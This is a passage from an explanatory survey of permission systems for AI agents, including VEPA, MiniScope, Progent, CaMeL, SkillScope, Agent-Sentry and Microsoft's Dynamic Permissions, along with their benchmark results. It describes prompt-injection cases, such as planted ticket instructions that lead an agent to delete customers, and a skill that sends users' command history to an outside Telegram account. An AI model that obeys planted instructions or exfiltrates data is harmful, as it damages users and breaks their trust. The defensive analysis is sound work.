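The verification step can't determine whether a rule is sensible. "Allow every deletion" would pass if no other rule refused any deletion.

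In the replay step, each candidate gets one score for repairing failures and another for preserving correct decisions. Both are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over "allow" and "refuse". VEPA chooses the candidate whose lower score is highest. This prevents it from ignoring either goal, but it can produce a poor trade, as these invented scores show:

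| Candidate | Failures repaired | Correct decisions preserved | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

VEPA would choose B, although B repairs only slightly more failures and breaks far more of what worked. A company that depends on existing behaviour could set a minimum for the preservation score instead.

The activation step estimates each rule's error rate from the labelled cases it covers. Before any evidence, VEPA treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *s* supporting cases and no contradictions, the median estimate is:

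1 − 0.5^(1/(*s* + 1))

A rule becomes active when this median is at most 5%, which takes 13 supporting cases. One contradiction raises the requirement to about 32 cases, and two raise it to about 51. If later feedback contradicts an active rule often enough, VEPA deactivates it.

A median of 5% means there is an even chance that the true error rate is higher. Being 95% sure that it is below 5% takes 58 supporting cases by the same calculation. The month-end report would take over a year to produce even 13. The count can also include the cases that prompted the model to write the rule, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest counting only separate or later cases.

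### VEPA's results and the missing reviewer

Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on 3,293 recorded examples from three safety and security benchmarks. In each round, the system judged new examples and then received the correct answers for half of them. The table shows results after ten rounds on a mixture of all three benchmarks. LiSA and AGrail store lessons in ordinary language for a model to apply, while RIPPER and Hoeffding Tree are older methods for learning rules from data. The last column gives the share of previously correct decisions that became wrong after updates.

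| System | F1 | Correct decisions broken |
|---|---|---|
| VEPA | 0.86 | 3.8% |
| LiSA | 0.80 | 8.5% |
| RIPPER | 0.79 | 12.7% |
| AGrail | 0.78 | 7.5% |
| Hoeffding Tree | 0.76 | 6.6% |

The F1 scores cover only examples that VEPA's active rules decided. In separate tests on each benchmark, those rules covered 80% to 89% of new examples by the final round. When a language model judged the rest, the combined system still did better than the alternatives.

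With feedback on 5% of examples, VEPA scored 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. When the researchers reversed 10% of the feedback labels at random, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.77. Removing the verification step reduced F1 by 0.13, and removing the evidence requirement reduced it by 0.03.

All the examples came from recordings, so the experiments don't test the feedback loop in which a refusal changes what an agent does next. VEPA also builds its rules from fixed categories, so it couldn't learn an $80 refund limit unless someone had already defined a category such as "refund above $80".

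The experiments take their feedback from the benchmarks' labels, with no human participants, and Nguyen and colleagues describe no step in which someone approves a rule before it takes effect. In a company, the labels would probably come from staff, and their hurried approvals could supply the 13 cases needed to activate a rule. The company could let VEPA activate new refusal rules automatically but hold each new "allow" rule for a reviewer. VEPA already lets users require stronger evidence for "allow" rules than for refusal rules.

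## Taking permissions from the task instead of the log

The methods described so far, including VEPA's revisions, rely on what an agent has done before. In an alternative approach, software works out from the request which permissions the current task requires, grants them for that run and withdraws them afterwards.

### Use is not authority

One reason to take permissions from the task is that a successful call in the log shows only that the old policy allowed it and that the model chose to make it. To find out whether the work required the call, or whether anyone entitled to decide had agreed to it, a reviewer has to consult another source, such as the company's written policy on deletions.

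Authority also depends on the request. The $42 refund to customer C-208 was right because that customer had paid twice. An identical refund would be wrong the next day if the same customer wrote in about a forgotten password. By observing another 3,000 runs, the company could learn more about how often the agent issues refunds, but it still couldn't tell whether the next one is due.

### A secret exposed by two ordinary calls

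*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University, 2026) gives an example in which every step looks normal. A user asks a coding agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from another project, then asks it to publish the whole new project on GitHub. The copied file contains a private API key, a secret code that gives access to another service, so publishing the project exposes the key. The researchers observed that this can happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku.

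Coding agents often copy configuration files and publish projects, so a policy learned from their logs would probably allow both. Adam and colleagues argue that a fixed policy can prevent the leak only through a blanket restriction, such as cutting off the network, which users would soon disable.

The example is also a problem for taking permissions from the task, because the user asked for both actions. Permissions based on the second request would let the agent publish the project with the key in it. To prevent the leak, a system needs information about what the file contains or where it came from. Adam and colleagues propose analysing each tool's code to find its effects, such as writing files or using the network, and restricting those effects with limits that can change from call to call. They assume that someone has already supplied a policy suited to the situation.

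### MiniScope: the smallest set of scopes for a plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, derive permissions from OAuth, the standard that many services use to give other programs limited access to a user's account. OAuth divides access into scopes, each of which covers a set of actions. The agent starts with no permissions, and the system then works as follows:

1. MiniScope groups a service's tools by scope. It treats a scope that covers more tools as broader and more sensitive.
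2. The agent receives a request and submits a plan of the tool calls it intends to make.
3. A solver finds the smallest set of permissions that covers every call in the plan.
4. If the user hasn't already granted those permissions, MiniScope asks for them, much as a phone asks before an app uses the camera.
5. MiniScope checks each call against the granted permissions. It also keeps the user's credentials away from the agent, so the agent can't bypass the check.

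Suppose the support agent's ticket system offers three scopes, and we use the number of tools in each scope as its cost.

| Scope | Tools covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| tickets.view | Read | 1 |
| tickets.respond | Read, reply | 2 |
| tickets.manage | Read, reply, merge, delete | 4 |

For a plan that reads a ticket and replies to it, the solver would choose tickets.respond. If the service didn't offer that scope, the solver would have to choose tickets.manage, which would also let the agent delete tickets. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope doesn't stop extra calls within a granted scope.

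The evaluation of MiniScope used requests that a language model wrote for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. MiniScope added at most 7% to the agent's running time. When language models chose the permissions instead, proprietary models reached 70% to 83% optimality and open models reached 20% to 34%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope's confirmation rate was between 18% and 60%, depending on the type of user.

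A second weakness is that the plan comes from the agent, which MiniScope treats as untrusted. If a planted message leads the agent to plan a deletion, the solver will find the smallest permission that allows deletions, and MiniScope will ask the user to grant it. The protection then depends on the user refusing, and participants in Yan's experiment often approved overreaching actions.

### Progent and CaMeL: a policy or a plan for each request

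Progent can use a language model to write a policy for each task. For ticket T-5512, the policy might allow the agent to read the ticket and refund customer C-208, but no other customer. An ordinary program then checks every call against the policy. If the task needs more permissions, the model can propose an update, and Progent checks whether it would widen the policy.

This can produce much narrower rules than a scope, because the policy can limit arguments as well as tools. But the model may misjudge what the task requires. Zhu and colleagues object that telling a model to follow least privilege doesn't guarantee that it will. Sequeira and colleagues add that the generated policies still need manual edits, and that using a model to draft them from untrusted content gives attackers another target.

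In CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), the planning model receives only the user's request and produces a graph of the tool calls and the data that should pass between them. A separate executor can call tools only as the graph specifies. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the plan might be to read the file, extract the account number and amount, and make the payment. An instruction in the file to delete a customer would have no effect, because the plan contains no deletion.

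The planner has to commit to a plan before it knows what the agent will find. If Dana asks the support agent to "deal with ticket T-5512", the planner can't tell from the request whether the customer wants a refund, a password or an apology. According to Sequeira and colleagues, CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks in another benchmark. They also say it is expensive because it calls language models repeatedly.

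Both systems need a request from someone trustworthy, so the company shouldn't use the text of a customer's ticket as the request.

### SkillScope: limits inside an agent skill

An agent skill is a reusable package of instructions, often with code, that teaches an agent how to do a particular job. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that tracks periods of focused work. If a user asks for a graph of the last seven days, the skill should read local records and draw the graph. But the skill also instructs the agent to send the report, network settings and the user's command history to an outside Telegram account.

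The researchers define an over-privileged action in terms of both authority and need:

over-privileged = sensitive **and** (not authorised by the request **or** not necessary for the task)

The same action can be allowed for one request and denied for another. For example, a skill that analyses code may send its report to an outside address if the user asked for that, but not if the user wanted a local summary.

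SkillScope builds a graph of the actions in a skill's instructions and code, and looks for sensitive ones that don't fit the skill's stated purpose. It then generates user requests that the skill might receive and runs the skill with and without each suspicious action. It confirms that an action is over-privileged if the request doesn't authorise it or the task still succeeds without it. Finally, it rewrites the skill so that the action can run only when the task meets a set condition.

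SkillScope achieved an F1 score of 94.53% on 200 skills that the researchers labelled by hand. Among 68,312 real skills, it identified 6,590 (9.6%) with over-privileged actions. Its rewriting made such actions run 88.56% less often, and every legitimate task in that test still succeeded.

More than one in ten of the over-privileged actions still ran. SkillScope can test only a limited number of generated requests, and it can't detect behaviour that appears in neither the skill's files nor the test runs. It limits only what a skill adds to an agent, so the company still needs a policy for the agent's other tools.

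### Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions

Microsoft announced a commercial version of task-based permissions in October 2026. Abdo (2026) presented the company's new controls for agents in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted'*, Abdo argued that the controls on a model's access must be outside the model, so the model can't tamper with them.

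Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* describes Microsoft's Dynamic Permissions feature, which gives an agent its own identity and only the authority it needs for an approved task, for as long as the task lasts. Organisation-wide policies set the outer limits, and high-impact actions can require human approval. Clubic's *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu* adds that an agent would start without standing permissions and could never have more permissions than its user.

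A related feature can reduce an agent's access during a run. If an expense agent reads suspicious instructions and then attempts something unrelated to its task, the system could withdraw its permission to approve expenses but still let it review them. This may help when a permission that was appropriate at the start of a task becomes dangerous partway through.

These are descriptions of what the product should do. Help Net Security reports no test of how often Dynamic Permissions withholds a permission an agent needs or grants one it doesn't. Its article also doesn't explain how the software determines what a task requires, which is the hardest part of the approach. One Microsoft executive cites the company's experience with hundreds of thousands of agents, but that is not a measurement of this feature.

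### How Agent-Sentry compares with Progent and CaMeL

Sequeira and colleagues compared Agent-Sentry, which learns from earlier runs, with Progent and CaMeL. They used their own benchmark and a smaller set of runs from two existing benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. In the table, "held-out" means they tested Agent-Sentry on runs it hadn't learned from.

| System | Own benchmark: benign runs allowed | Own benchmark: attacks blocked | Existing benchmarks: benign runs allowed | Existing benchmarks: attacks blocked |
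|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, XGBoost, held-out | 96.4% | 96.8% | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Agent-Sentry, rules, held-out | 89.3% | 95.3% | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Agent-Sentry, rules, same runs | 99.8% | 94.4% | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| Progent | 69.2% | 97.7% | 93.7% | 88.4% |
| CaMeL | Not tested | Not tested | 31.0% | 99.3% |

The 95.1% and 94.3% in the paper's abstract come from rules that the researchers fitted and tested on the same runs. They defend this by noting that the policies for Progent and CaMeL also drew on the full benchmark. But the held-out figures of 87.1% and 93.2% are a better guide to how the rules would handle future work.

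With those figures, Agent-Sentry no longer beats Progent on both measures. On the existing benchmarks, Progent allowed more legitimate work, while Agent-Sentry's rules blocked more attacks. The set contains only 126 benign runs, so the difference of 6.6 percentage points is about eight runs.

The comparison also didn't test Progent's policies for individual tasks. Sequeira and colleagues gave Progent one fixed policy for each of the seven agents, and wrote three of those policies themselves. For their own benchmark, they updated Progent's lists of allowed and blocked values from the benign runs, so in that test its policy was closer to a simple one learned from a log than to one taken from the task.

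In some tasks from one of their examples, the user asks an office agent to email Lily White. In others, the user asks only to delete a calendar event, and an attacker tries to make the agent email Lily. A fixed list has to either allow her address in both cases or block it in both. Agent-Sentry can tell these cases apart by checking where the address came from and what the user asked for. A Progent policy written for each task might also do this, by including Lily's address only when the user wants to email her.

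CaMeL's 31.0% is difficult to compare with the other results. Agent-Sentry and Progent checked recorded runs, and the benign ones were all runs in which an agent had completed the user's task. CaMeL can't use another agent's recordings, so it had to carry out the tasks itself, using GPT-4o-mini. Some of its failures may have come from that small, older model rather than from CaMeL's restrictions. It was also slower, at 26.6 seconds per run compared with 4.3 for Progent and 4.3 to 5.5 for Agent-Sentry.

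### Work that nobody foresaw

Defenders of logs can reply that a policy written in advance leaves out legitimate work that nobody thought of. Zhu and colleagues similarly say that rules in general are rarely exhaustive and often make agents less useful. A log records the odd jobs that people forget to mention, such as the month-end report, which the support manager might leave out when listing the agent's duties.

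The case for using logs is strongest when a request is vague. A planner can infer little from "Deal with this ticket", but logs of 3,000 earlier runs show that the agent usually reads the customer's record and often finishes by sending a reply. A policy based on those runs can allow steps that depend on what the agent finds.

But a log only records work that has already happened. The support agent's learned policy, for example, didn't cover the cancellations after the outage, while software that read those tickets could have recognised what the customers wanted. Each approach can therefore miss work that the other would allow. The reply also leaves the objection about authority unanswered, because a complete record of what the agent does doesn't establish what it is authorised to do today.

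### A learned limit with a grant for each task

A company could use the log to set an outer limit for the agent, have a person approve it, and then give each run a narrower grant based on its task. If *L* is the set of calls that the outer limit allows and *T* is the set that the task's grant allows, the agent can make only the calls in both:

allowed in this run = *L* ∩ *T*

The table shows how this might work for the support agent, whose approved policy allows refunds of up to $80 and no deletions.

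| Task | Grant for this run | What the outer limit does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a password question | Read the ticket and customer record, reply | Allows all three | The agent can't issue a refund |
| Resolve a double charge of $42 | The same, plus a refund to that customer | Allows the refund | The refund goes through |
| Resolve a ticket with planted instructions | Wrongly includes customer.delete | Forbids deletions | The system refuses the deletion |
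| Cancel a duplicate order | Includes order.cancel | Doesn't cover cancellations | The request goes to a person |

The task's grant answers much of the objection about authority, because a refund permission the agent used yesterday isn't available for today's password question. The outer limit restricts the damage if the software misreads the task or an attacker influences it. A request outside that limit should go to a person unless the company has forbidden the action outright. If the task's grant could widen the limit automatically, the limit would offer no protection.

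The disadvantage is that legitimate work has to pass both checks. Suppose the outer limit wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate runs and the task grants wrongly refuse 5%. If those errors are independent, the combined system refuses:

1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9%

If each check misses 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. But the errors probably overlap, because a dishonest customer's convincing complaint can fit both the task and the log.

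Sequeira and colleagues compare a learned limit with two alternatives but don't test them in combination. Noyan's experiment comes closer because it combines a department's limit with permissions predicted for each task, but it doesn't show how an outer limit learned from a real agent's log would perform. PRISM also assigns each task a learned role, but it learns the roles by removing tools in a test environment.

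A direct test would run the same requests live under the learned limit alone, the task grants alone, and both together. It would need to include vague requests, rare jobs, and attacks that resemble ordinary work, and count both failed tasks and successful attacks.
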